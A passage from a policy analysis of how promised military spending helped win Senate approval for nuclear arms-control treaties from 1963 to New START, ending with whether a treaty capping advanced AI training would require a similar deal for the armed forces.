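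An earlier vote supports the view that the ban itself was the obstacle. In September 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It attached safeguards to these treaties too, including a promise to continue underground testing. The test ban had a very similar package but was clearly defeated. The main differences were that the 1990 treaties let the laboratories go on testing and that a Republican president supported them.

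### The nuclear budget before New START

New START limited deployed warheads but explicitly allowed both countries to modernize their long-range weapons, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010). An American program to rebuild warheads and replace old factories would therefore not conflict with the treaty.

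In December 2009, while New START was still being negotiated, 41 senators wrote to President Obama that the reductions under discussion would require money for modernization, starting with his next budget. That was seven more than the 34 needed to block a treaty. Congress had also passed a law whose section 1251 required the president to submit a ten-year plan for nuclear weapons, known as the 1251 report.

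The money at issue was mainly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories and factories. Some of its buildings dated from the 1940s. Kyl had asked a manager at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, about his biggest concern, and the man said it was keeping the place going for another 10 or 12 years.

In February 2010 Obama requested $7 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2011, $624 million more than the year before. According to *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif 2010), the plan Obama sent to the Senate with the treaty in May called for $80 billion over ten years. The plan also listed $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Much of this would have gone to maintaining and upgrading existing weapons.

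Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, was not satisfied. In August he denied that he was setting a price for his support but said the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). He wanted Congress to appropriate extra money, and he wanted to look at the administration's future budget plans, so that the program would not "go for a while and peter out".

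The administration made large concessions to him. In September it persuaded Congress to exempt the NNSA's weapons budget from a temporary freeze that covered most of the government. In November it added about $5 billion to the ten-year plan, raising the total to more than $85 billion. Of the new money, $4.1 billion was for fiscal 2012 to 2016. Officials also finished the 2012 budget request early so that senators could see it before they voted.

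### Obama's letter and Kyl's vote

On December 16 four senior members of the Appropriations Committee, two from each party, wrote to Obama that they supported both the treaty and full funding for the plan, and asked him to include the money in his future budgets. Obama replied to Lamar Alexander, one of the two Republicans, on December 20, promising to pursue the programs "for as long as I am President" and to report on them every year. He also said that if he had to limit other spending, he would treat the nuclear weapons budget like defense spending. The letters appear in the Congressional Record (2010) for December 21.

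Alexander announced the next morning that he would vote for the treaty. He gave the $85 billion plan as one of his reasons, along with the inspections in Russia, the support of former Republican secretaries of state and the military's assurance that the treaty did not restrict missile defenses. But he made clear that the plan was essential, saying that cutting warheads without it could leave the country with "a collection of wet matches".

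Kyl was still asking for more on December 22, the day of the vote. He wanted the president to certify an intention to speed up the design of two large buildings, one for plutonium work at Los Alamos and one for uranium work at Oak Ridge. Once the designs were complete, the president would also have to ask for several years of funding in a single request. Kyl complained that the November plan had delayed the buildings from 2020 to 2023 and 2024. John Kerry, who was managing the treaty on the Senate floor, answered that money could not make engineers finish a complicated design much faster. The Senate accepted a softened version of Kyl's proposal as a condition of the treaty.

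The Senate then approved New START by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted against it, but thirteen other Republicans voted for it, including Alexander, his fellow appropriator Thad Cochran, and Bob Corker of Tennessee, who had worked with Kyl on the budget.

He had never said that the money would win his vote, so he broke no promise by opposing the treaty. In the debate, he denied that the extra $4 billion was part of a negotiation and argued that the United States had to modernize its nuclear weapons with or without the treaty (Congressional Record, December 22, 2010). He could therefore ask for money because of the treaty and still oppose it. Opponents also had objections that more money could not resolve. John Cornyn of Texas, for example, complained that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and might restrict missile defenses.

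Corker drew the opposite conclusion from the same budget. He agreed that the treaty and modernization were different things, but he had no doubt that the administration had made its modernization commitments only because of the treaty. Those commitments made the vote easy for him, and he credited Kyl with obtaining them. The promised spending therefore won over colleagues who cared about the same programs, but not Kyl, who had negotiated it.

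It is harder to say whether the money decided the outcome. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, so seven supporters would have had to switch to defeat it. Alexander and Corker tied their votes closely to the spending, and Cochran signed the appropriators' letter. The other four would have to be senators whose reasons are not in these records. The spending plausibly moved that many, since 41 senators had asked for it a year earlier.

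### How much of the $85 billion was new

The $85 billion that Kreps and colleagues treat as Obama's main payment for New START is the cost of the entire ten-year program. Most of it would have gone to keeping the laboratories and factories running, which the government had to do anyway. The size of the increase depends on what level of spending it is measured against.

| Baseline for fiscal 2011–2020 | Ten-year cost | Added by the November plan |
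|---|---|---|
| The 2010 budget, with no increases | $64 billion | About $21 billion |
| The starting figure Kerry used in the debate | $70 billion | About $15 billion |
| The plan of May 2010 | $80 billion | About $5 billion |

The first row overstates the increase because it ignores inflation. Just keeping up with inflation of 2 percent a year would cost about $71 billion over the decade, which is close to Kerry's figure.

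The last row is the best measure of what Kyl gained by bargaining after May. It shows an extra $5 billion on a ten-year plan of $80 billion, or about 6 percent. The percentage increase was larger for fiscal 2012 to 2016, the years for which Obama would write the budgets, when an extra $4.1 billion raised the plan by about 11 percent. But Kyl pointed out that a quarter of the $4.1 billion would pay for pensions that the laboratories' contractors already owed. The budget table that Alexander put in the record supports him, showing $0.2 billion a year for pension costs over those five years. Without the pension money, the ten-year increase is about $4 billion, or 5 percent.

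Even this figure may be too high. In the official explanation quoted by Reif, the administration said it had raised its estimates because it knew more about the warheads and had made progress in designing the two buildings. The explanation does not mention senators. Some of these costs would probably have appeared in later budgets without Kyl. On the other hand, the May 2010 plan may already have included a payment, because the administration wrote it after receiving the letter from 41 senators. If so, the increment could be closer to $15 billion.

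The most likely answer is between $4 billion and $15 billion, though much of the upper part of that range is in doubt. The administration had its own reasons to spend more, and Obama's promises committed him to a program his defense secretary already wanted. Robert Gates had spent four years trying to get money for the nuclear weapons complex, and he said the country could not reduce its stockpile without either testing or modernization.

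### What separated the successes from the failures

The Joint Chiefs endorsed all three treaties, as they had endorsed the 1963 test ban and SALT I, and presidents offered defense programs in all five cases. The endorsements and the programs may have been necessary to win approval for a treaty, but they were clearly not enough to guarantee it.

The number of votes a president needed from the other party mattered a great deal. In December 2010 Obama had 58 votes from Democrats and their independent allies, so he needed only seven Republicans. In 1999 there were 45 Democrats, so Clinton needed at least 22 Republicans. A weapons budget can persuade a few senators who are already close to voting yes, but it is much less likely to win over 22 members of a party that has other reasons to defeat the president. This explanation fits SALT II less well. Carter had 58 Democrats, but two of them, Jackson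 and Nunn, were among the senators he had most trouble satisfying.

It also mattered whether money could answer the objection. In 2010 wavering senators worried that a smaller stockpile would be unreliable, and new factories would help with that. Opponents of the comprehensive test ban wanted to keep the option of testing, which the treaty would take away. Money could answer only some of the objections to SALT II. More weapons could make up for some of the military imbalance, but they could not make the Soviets behave with more restraint.

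Promised spending is also more persuasive if senators expect to lose it along with the treaty. In 1999 the stewardship program already existed, so a senator could reject the test ban and expect the program to continue, at least for a time. The risk of losing the spending was greater in 2010. Brent Scowcroft, a former Republican national security adviser, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, warned that defeating New START might break the agreement between the parties and "result in no modernization of our forces". They argued that the treaty gave Democrats who disliked nuclear weapons a reason to fund them.

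Obama made his promise believable more quickly than Kissinger's 1979 proposal would have allowed. Kissinger wanted Congress to begin providing the money before the Senate voted, which would have left a treaty vulnerable to whatever the other country did in the meantime. Obama instead put his commitment in writing and relied on written support from four senators who would help decide the budget. The letters took only four days, though they did not bind Congress.

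## What the promised programs did after the votes

Senator Muskie complained in 1972 that arms agreements speed up the arms race in whatever areas they leave open. Michael Krepon made a similar point in *Cruise Missiles* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), writing that as negotiators squeezed the air out of some compartments of the arms race, others "would balloon up". If they are right, promising military spending to win votes for a treaty can defeat the treaty's purpose. This happens only if the government would not otherwise have paid for the promised program, the program restores the capability that the treaty banned or opens a new competition, and the program outlasts the deal.

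None of the programs promised in the nuclear deals clearly meets all three conditions. The preparations for atmospheric testing were mostly an addition to existing plans, but the United States never used them and eventually gave them up. Underground tests and the nuclear modernization of the 2010s had much larger effects, but the government would probably have paid for most of both anyway. The long-range cruise missile comes closest because it held up the SALT II talks for years, but Laird had started work on it before Nixon signed SALT I.

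### Underground tests after 1963

The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, not counting joint tests with Britain.

| Years | US tests per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–1958 | 24 on average |
| 1959–1960 | None |
| 1961 | 10 |
| 1962 | 96 |
| 1963 | 47 |
| 1964–1969 | 46 on average |
| 1970–1979 | 23 on average |
| 1980–1991 | 14 on average |
| 1992 | 6 |

The United States conducted 96 tests in 1962, about 40 of which were not underground. The total was unusually high because the country was responding to the Soviet test series of the previous autumn. After the treaty, it conducted about 46 underground tests a year, somewhat fewer than in 1962 but nearly twice as many as all US tests in an average year of the 1950s.

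In 1963 nobody knew how much the laboratories could learn from underground tests. By 1971 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, was sure they had learned a great deal. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that the tests since 1963 had given the military fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable its missiles were during launch and reentry. Without the tests, he said, the military would have had, instead of the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, systems "which at best could be a fraction as effective" against defended targets, and an effective missile defense would most likely have been impossible.

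Poseidon and Minuteman III were the first American missiles with MIRVs. If Walske was right, underground testing, which the treaty still allowed, helped produce the weapons that later made both countries fear for their ICBMs.

But Walske was defending a program in his own area of responsibility, and he was comparing it with no testing at all. Kennedy's promise made a smaller difference, because the treaty allowed underground tests whether or not he promised them, and the AEC's earlier budget had already included about two thirds of the first year's testing money. With that money, the laboratories would presumably still have tested warheads for the new missiles. Nobody knows how long the AEC would have kept to its lower budget.

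The underground tests also did not undo one of the treaty's main benefits. Kennedy had wanted to address public fears of radioactive fallout, and testing underground prevented most of that fallout regardless of the number of tests.

### Preparations that the United States never used

Readiness to test in the atmosphere was the most expensive addition to the AEC's first budget after the treaty. If the AEC had kept to its 1963 spending plan until 1976, it would have spent roughly $350 million on readiness, on top of the Defense Department's share. Actual spending may have been quite different, because Congress set the amount each year.

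In January 1976 President Ford reduced the commitment to stay ready for atmospheric tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, a return to atmospheric testing would probably have been unpopular, and staying ready was expensive. Underground testing was also one of the promised programs, so its success had weakened the case for keeping the atmospheric program ready.

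Ford's "basic capability" also dropped the two-month target set in 1963. The Chiefs had worried that the Soviet Union might suddenly leave the treaty, and a slow return to testing would have been little help if it had. Congress ended even the reduced program in 1993, after the Soviet Union broke up.

The preparations may still have been worthwhile as a hedge against cheating, even if nobody cheated. But Moscow had its own reasons to stay in the treaty, since it could also test underground, and there is no way to tell whether American readiness influenced its decision. Either way, the program did not bring back the tests the treaty had banned.

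### A one-year program that became Tomahawk

Some in the Navy did not expect the cruise missile program that Laird requested in June 1972 to last. That month a captain on the Navy staff telephoned Walter Locke, who managed the Navy's cruise missile work, and told him to "do the right thing" with the new money. He meant that Locke should spend it on work the Navy could use after the program ended, which he implied would be in a year. Engel, a Navy commander, writes in his history of the missile in *The Politics of Naval Innovation* that people saw the program as a bargaining chip for SALT that also pleased hawks in Congress.

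The program survived partly because surface-fleet officers wanted a long-range missile for attacking ships, and the nuclear version would cover most of the development costs. In 1973 supporters of the anti-ship version admitted that they had no urgent military need for it but argued that it would add little to the total cost. Locke's team also found that the missile could fit into an ordinary torpedo tube, so the Navy did not have to build a new submarine to carry it.

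The Joint Chiefs asked for faster work on the cruise missile in 1972, when they set out their terms for supporting SALT I, but much of the military still did not want it. The Air Force resisted the air-launched version, and the Army refused to develop the ground-launched one. The admirals in charge of aircraft carriers feared that an anti-ship missile would take over work done by their planes. Civilians had to force the missile on the services. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense from 1973, championed it, and in 1977 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered the Air Force and Navy to hand their cruise missile budgets to a joint office.

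The resulting missile, later named Tomahawk, was hard to limit by treaty. Huisken describes a weapon about 20 feet long that flew below 200 feet and looked no bigger than a seagull on radar. It corrected its course by comparing the ground beneath it with a map in its computer. An observer could not reliably tell from the outside how far it could fly or whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

This ambiguity badly damaged the SALT II talks. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford accepted a range limit of 600 kilometers on missiles launched from bombers. The Americans later argued that the limit applied only to ballistic missiles, while the Soviets insisted that it also covered cruise missiles. Over the next four years, according to Huisken, disputes over the cruise missile repeatedly halted the negotiations. The Soviets also worried that West Germany might acquire cruise missiles.

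The final agreement dealt with cruise missiles in two ways:

- The treaty counted each aircraft with long-range cruise missiles as if it were a missile with MIRVs. An aircraft of an existing type could carry up to 20, and the average across all types could not exceed 28.
- A protocol limited deployed ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles to a range of 600 kilometers until the end of 1981. Both countries could test longer-range ones.

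The United States wanted the cruise missile partly as a bargaining chip, but as more officials came to value it, negotiators had less freedom to trade it away. The missile also helped start a new competition. By February 1979 the Soviets were testing their own air-launched cruise missile, and the United States had spent years cutting back its air defenses because Soviet bombers seemed to pose little threat. Huisken concluded that both countries were under strong pressure to improve their defenses, which would lead to more work on bombers and their missiles.

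American officials saw a benefit in this competition. Analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have to spend $60 billion on planes, radars and missiles for a respectable defense against air-launched cruise missiles, nearly ten times what it cost to pose the threat. That money would not go into offensive weapons. But Huisken pointed out that the same reasoning worked for the Soviets, whose missile was less capable but faced much weaker defenses.

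The worst fears about nuclear cruise missiles did not come true. Krepon judged that the nuclear versions were not very useful to major powers, but that the conventional versions were, and that the conventional ones helped turn the Pentagon's interest away from nuclear weapons. By the Gulf War of 1991, Tomahawk was known mainly as a conventional weapon, an outcome nobody had promised the Joint Chiefs in 1972.

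It is also doubtful how much of this history the SALT I deal caused. Engel writes that the secretary of defense had started a strategic cruise missile program with a memo in January 1972, four months before the signing, although Congress never appropriated the money it relied on. He also finds that every type of cruise missile needed senior officials' help to start or continue at each crucial stage. The promise of June 1972 got the missile through its first year, and later officials continued it for their own reasons.

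### Trident, the B-1 and the defense of Washington

The government kept its 1972 promise on Trident more fully than its others, though the program took longer than planners had hoped. In 1979 the Navy began deploying the first Trident missile, which could fly 4,000 nautical miles, compared with 2,500 for Poseidon. The first Trident submarine entered service in 1981, and the Navy eventually built eighteen.

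Trident's longer range gave American submarines much more ocean to hide in, which made the missiles harder to destroy. The United States therefore had less reason to fear a surprise attack. Trident, which Nixon had wanted anyway, also modernized the American force without getting around the freeze, because SALT I required new submarine launchers to replace older ones.

In 1977, the year the White House changed parties, President Carter canceled the B-1 bomber that had been promised in 1972. The air-launched cruise missile, another promised weapon, then became the main way to keep the older B-52s useful. Huisken thought the missile strengthened the bomber force at least as much as the B-1 would have, for much less money. But relying on it also made the Carter administration less willing to accept limits on cruise missiles in SALT II.

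President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, and the Air Force bought 100 of them. These aircraft are hard to attribute to the SALT I deal, since Reagan was increasing military spending across the board and had made no promise to the Joint Chiefs in 1972. But without that deal, he might have had less of a program to revive.

The United States never built the missile-defense site around Washington. In 1974 it agreed with the Soviet Union that each country would keep only one site, and in 1976 it closed its site at Grand Forks. The United States had already lost its site at Malmstrom because of the demand for a Washington site, but the promise led to almost no spending.

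### Paying for confidence without tests

Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for the stockpile stewardship program and related nuclear weapons work between fiscal years 1996 and 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. That averaged about $5.3 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation. Congress gave the program an average of 1.9 percent more than presidents requested, and the budget grew by 5.2 percent a year from fiscal 1997.

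Most of this money came after the Senate had rejected the comprehensive test ban, so it could not have caused the treaty's defeat, and it did not lead the United States to resume testing. Clinton's safeguards never took effect as binding conditions, but Congress kept funding the most expensive of them, stewardship, for another decade. This is the best evidence in any of these cases of what would have happened without a treaty, and it suggests that the government would have funded stewardship anyway as long as it was not testing.

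The program's supporters say it has given the country confidence in its weapons without nuclear tests. By 2009 the secretaries of defense and energy had sent the president 13 annual assessments that the weapons were safe and reliable. The laboratories had new lasers, X-ray machines and computers, and were extending the life of the W76, the most numerous warhead in the arsenal. That work also showed how easily skills could disappear, because the program's managers had to make a considerable effort to recover the process for making Fogbank, a material in the W76.

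Others thought the money was not enough. Robert Gates warned of a "serious brain drain" among weapons designers and technicians. The director of Livermore said that cuts were eroding the laboratory's ability to improve its computer models. Laboratory directors have an interest in larger budgets and a professional interest in saying that their weapons work, so both their complaints and their assurances should be treated with some caution.

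The monitoring equipment also had problems. A network of 152 seismic stations helped detect underground explosions, but one of its main types of instrument had been out of production for ten years by 2009, and another was failing three times as often as before.

Supporters and opponents of the test ban could disagree about whether this record showed that the government had kept its promises. The Congressional Research Service thought the main reason was that the safeguards included so little detail about how to carry them out. For example, they committed the government to "modern" laboratories but set no budget or number of scientists.

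### The nuclear budget after New START

On January 31, 2011, less than six weeks after the Senate approved New START, Kyl accused the administration of failing to secure Russian agreement on what the treaty meant. In the same speech, printed as *New START Treaty* (Kyl 2011), he warned the administration to keep its promises. He used his strongest language about missile defense, which Obama had told senators he would continue to develop. Press reports now hinted at budget cuts, and Kyl said that if the reports were accurate, they suggested that "the Senate was misled".

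He called the $85 billion plan a critical first step, asked for both of the new buildings by 2020 and said senators would watch the next budget carefully, but he did not claim that Obama had already broken his promise on nuclear weapons. He could also cite a condition the Senate had attached to the treaty. If funding fell short of the ten-year plan, the president would have to report how he would make up the difference and whether remaining a party was still in the national interest. Unlike the earlier safeguards, this condition gave senators a figure to measure performance against. It also made a funding shortfall a possible reason to leave the treaty.

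In 2012 the administration postponed one of the buildings it had promised, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, by at least five years, and it later abandoned the design. Total spending on nuclear forces nevertheless rose far above the amounts discussed in 2010. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, projects ten years of nuclear spending every two years.

| Estimate published | Years covered | Projected cost |
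|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015–2024 | $348 billion |
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $946 billion |

The first figure comes from *CBO Estimates Costs of Nuclear Forces* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the last from the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). The others are given in, or follow from, two earlier CBO reports, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* and *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032*.

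These totals include missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems, whereas the $85 billion plan was only for the NNSA's weapons work. The closest match in the 2015 estimate is $79 billion for the weapons laboratories and their supporting activities, near what Obama had promised. Later estimates are higher partly because of inflation and partly because each covers more of the years when the government will be building new weapons.

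Of the $946 billion in the latest estimate, $357 billion is for operating and supporting the forces and $309 billion is for modernizing weapons and the systems that deliver them, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2025). Another $129 billion allows for costs above the planned budgets. The total may still be too low, since Landay reported for Reuters that it leaves out an 81 percent cost overrun on Sentinel, the new ICBM. The Pentagon revoked the missile's development approval because of the overrun and expected to make a new decision by the end of 2026. The Air Force hopes to start deploying it in the early 2030s (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

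Very little of this growth can be traced to the bargaining over New START. The deal seems to have added at most $15 billion to the ten-year plan, or about 4 percent of the CBO's 2015 estimate. The missiles, submarines and bombers were getting old, and a government that wanted to keep them would have had to replace them anyway. But if Scowcroft and Garn were right in 2010 that the treaty gave Democrats a reason to fund nuclear weapons, it may have secured support for programs that cost far more than Kyl's increase. A budget plan could not show whether it did.

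### What followed the treaty's expiry

New START expired on February 5, 2026. During its 15 years, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons and inspected each other's bases, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but both governments said they still observed the limits. So while New START was in force, the modernization program did not restore the larger deployed force that the treaty had ruled out.

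That began to change within days. The Navy started loading more missiles onto some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). The Air Force said that, if ordered, it could put more warheads on its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each. It was also ready to make all 76 of its B-52s nuclear-capable again, including 30 it had converted to conventional use, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. In March the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed reentry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*.

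These steps relied on missiles and bombers that were in service long before New START. The money promised in 2010 probably helped by keeping spare warheads usable, the sort of hedge senators had wanted. Someone who wanted permanent reductions would see the same hedge as a way to reverse them.

The treaty ended for reasons other than the modernization program. President Trump called New START badly negotiated and accused Russia of violating it. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when China was building up its forces. He also objected that New START left out Russia's tactical weapons. Cornyn had raised the objection about tactical weapons in 2010, and Obama's spending promises did not address it.

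*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The weapons programs had outlasted the treaty, and nothing had yet replaced it.

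The expiry also put pressure on the policy of not testing. In February Semafor reported that the State Department had suggested the United States could resume nuclear tests, as it believed Russia and China had already done. This argument for testing was based on what rivals were doing, so it applied no matter how much confidence the stewardship program gave scientists in American warheads.

### Broken promises and the military's consent

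A promise of military spending is supposed to keep the armed forces behind a treaty after the vote. SALT I shows how this can go wrong. In *The United States and SALT*, an excerpt from a 1979 film that the American Security Council made to oppose SALT II, Admiral Moorer listed the programs Nixon's commitment was meant to produce: the Trident submarine, the MX missile, the cruise missile, the B-1 and advanced research. A speaker then complains that every program "promised in order to get SALT I" had been "canceled, delayed, or stretched out". The transcript does not name the speakers, so this line may not be Moorer's, but it completes his complaint.

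The charge was fair for the B-1, which Carter had canceled, and for Trident, which was late. It was less fair for the cruise missile, which had begun as a single submarine weapon and by 1979 had air-, sea- and ground-launched versions in advanced development. The Chiefs had not included the MX in their June 1972 list, although it might have come under their general demand for modernized forces.

Still, the grievance increased the spending needed to win support for the next treaty. Carter had saved money by canceling the B-1, but afterward the Joint Chiefs, Kissinger and others had less faith in a president's word. The Chiefs wanted a commitment to the MX, and Kissinger wanted funding before the vote.

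The test-ban promises lasted better. The United States tested underground for 29 years after Kennedy's letter, and Congress continued to fund the laboratories after the tests stopped. Few people objected when Ford and later Congress dropped the readiness to test in the atmosphere, because circumstances had changed. The Chiefs supported the comprehensive test ban in 1999. The safeguards may not be what kept the military's consent for a generation, because underground testing itself gave the military much of what it wanted from a test program. The Chiefs might have been just as content with the treaty if Kennedy had allowed the tests without promising anything.

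### What would have happened otherwise

Whether a deal defeated the purpose of its treaty depends partly on whether the treaty would have passed without it. If it would have passed anyway, the deal only added military spending, and any harm the extra programs did counts against the deal. If the treaty would have failed, the deal should be compared with having no treaty, which would have left the government free to build the prohibited weapons as well as most of the promised ones.

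The 1963 test ban and SALT I passed easily, so the first comparison is probably the right one for them, unless the Chiefs would have turned against them without the promised programs. If it is, the cruise missile's effect on SALT II was a real drawback of SALT I, to the extent that Laird's June request kept the missile program going. New START came much closer to defeat. Without the treaty, the United States would have lost the inspections and the limits, and would probably still have rebuilt its laboratories and submarines, so that deal looks much better.

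Some of these judgments rest on evidence. Congress funded stewardship without a test ban treaty, and the AEC's earlier budget shows roughly what testing would have cost without Kennedy's promise. For Trident and the B-1, the only evidence is the budget Nixon had already requested, which does not show how much Congress would have cut if Laird had not tied the weapons to SALT I. The cruise missile is even harder to judge because its survival depended on a few people. Engel cites the view that the United States would not have had the missile without Clements, who took office after Nixon had made his promise.

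## Would an AI treaty need a compensation deal?

General AI models became everyday tools in the US armed forces in 2026, and a treaty that stopped companies from building better ones would deny the military something it wants. If the nuclear cases are a guide, a president might have to promise more of the military AI that the treaty still allowed. Neither the officials handling the AI talks with China nor the senator leading the campaign to ban superintelligence proposed such a deal in their reported statements from autumn 2026.

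The argument for a deal rests on five premises:

1. Congress, or at least the Senate, would have to approve the treaty.
2. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would lose something they value.
3. Their opposition could block approval.
4. They would accept permitted military AI as a substitute.
5. Nothing cheaper would win them over.

The premises about Congress and the military's loss hold up fairly well for a treaty with strict limits, but the other three are more doubtful. AI companies may have more power to block a treaty than the Joint Chiefs do, and narrow military systems may be a poor substitute for general ones.

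### The kind of treaty in question

A compensation deal makes sense only if the treaty restricts the most capable general AI but still allows narrower military systems. The president would have nothing to promise the armed forces if the treaty banned all military AI, and no loss to compensate them for if it exempted them completely.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has written a detailed draft of such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress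 toward superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the process that produces a model or changes it.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
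| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Some developers had already used more computing power than the upper limit allows. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also restricts research that would make general models more capable, because better methods would let developers do more with the same computing power.

The training limits apply to governments as well as companies, and the article that sets them does not explicitly exempt military training. A technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". But the United States and China could each veto its decisions, so either could stop the other's military from training a large model for missile defense.

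Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the US technological lead in AI and might leak sensitive information during inspections. Senior officers would probably raise both objections. The draft is illustrative, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to change the numbers. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In the version of the MIRI draft published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

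### Whether Congress would have to approve it

None of the main steps in AI diplomacy in 2026 needed a Senate vote. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

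The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This pledge limits what commanders may leave to AI, but not how capable the AI can become. The armed forces would give up little if they already meant to keep people in charge of such decisions.

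The domestic agreement that autumn was weaker still. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

Trump showed no interest in going further. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told the Shenzhen summit the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

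A future president who wanted real limits might try to keep avoiding the Senate, as Obama did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which took effect even though he never submitted it as a treaty. But that deal mainly restricted Iran. A treaty like MIRI's would restrict American companies, require the government to track their chips and bring Chinese inspectors into American data centers. A president would almost certainly need new laws for this, even if the international agreement were only a political commitment.

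The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would supply some of those laws. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill was still in committee this autumn (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Sanders intends to revive it in January, when the new Congress meets (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

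Congress could approve the limits by legislation, as it did the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. A president would then need 60 senators instead of 67 and might have to promise less, but the House would also have to approve the limits.

Supporters of strict limits also have a reason to want a treaty or a law even where a president could act without one. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose may have to last for decades. Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after Obama made it. A president can withdraw from a treaty too, but a law stays in force until Congress repeals it.

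### What the armed forces would lose

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on August 31, 2026. The platform is open to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

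GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). More than 1.7 million people had used it by the end of August (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*), and in September Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

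These counts show how widely the platform has been used, but not how much users depend on it. Someone who used it once to shorten an email counts as a user. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily users", but the Pentagon's August figure includes everyone who has ever used the platform, so daily use in June was probably lower than that.

*The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) provides better evidence of reliance. In January the Navy made GenAI.mil its required generative AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and told its commands to switch by April 30. The Pentagon also told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that would normally take a much larger staff six to nine months. This is one example, chosen by the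 Pentagon to show that the platform works.

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend its models for combat. The Pentagon is developing separate AI for classified networks and for combat. Much less has been disclosed about those systems, or about what the intelligence agencies use, so the public evidence of reliance on AI mostly concerns planning, logistics and paperwork.

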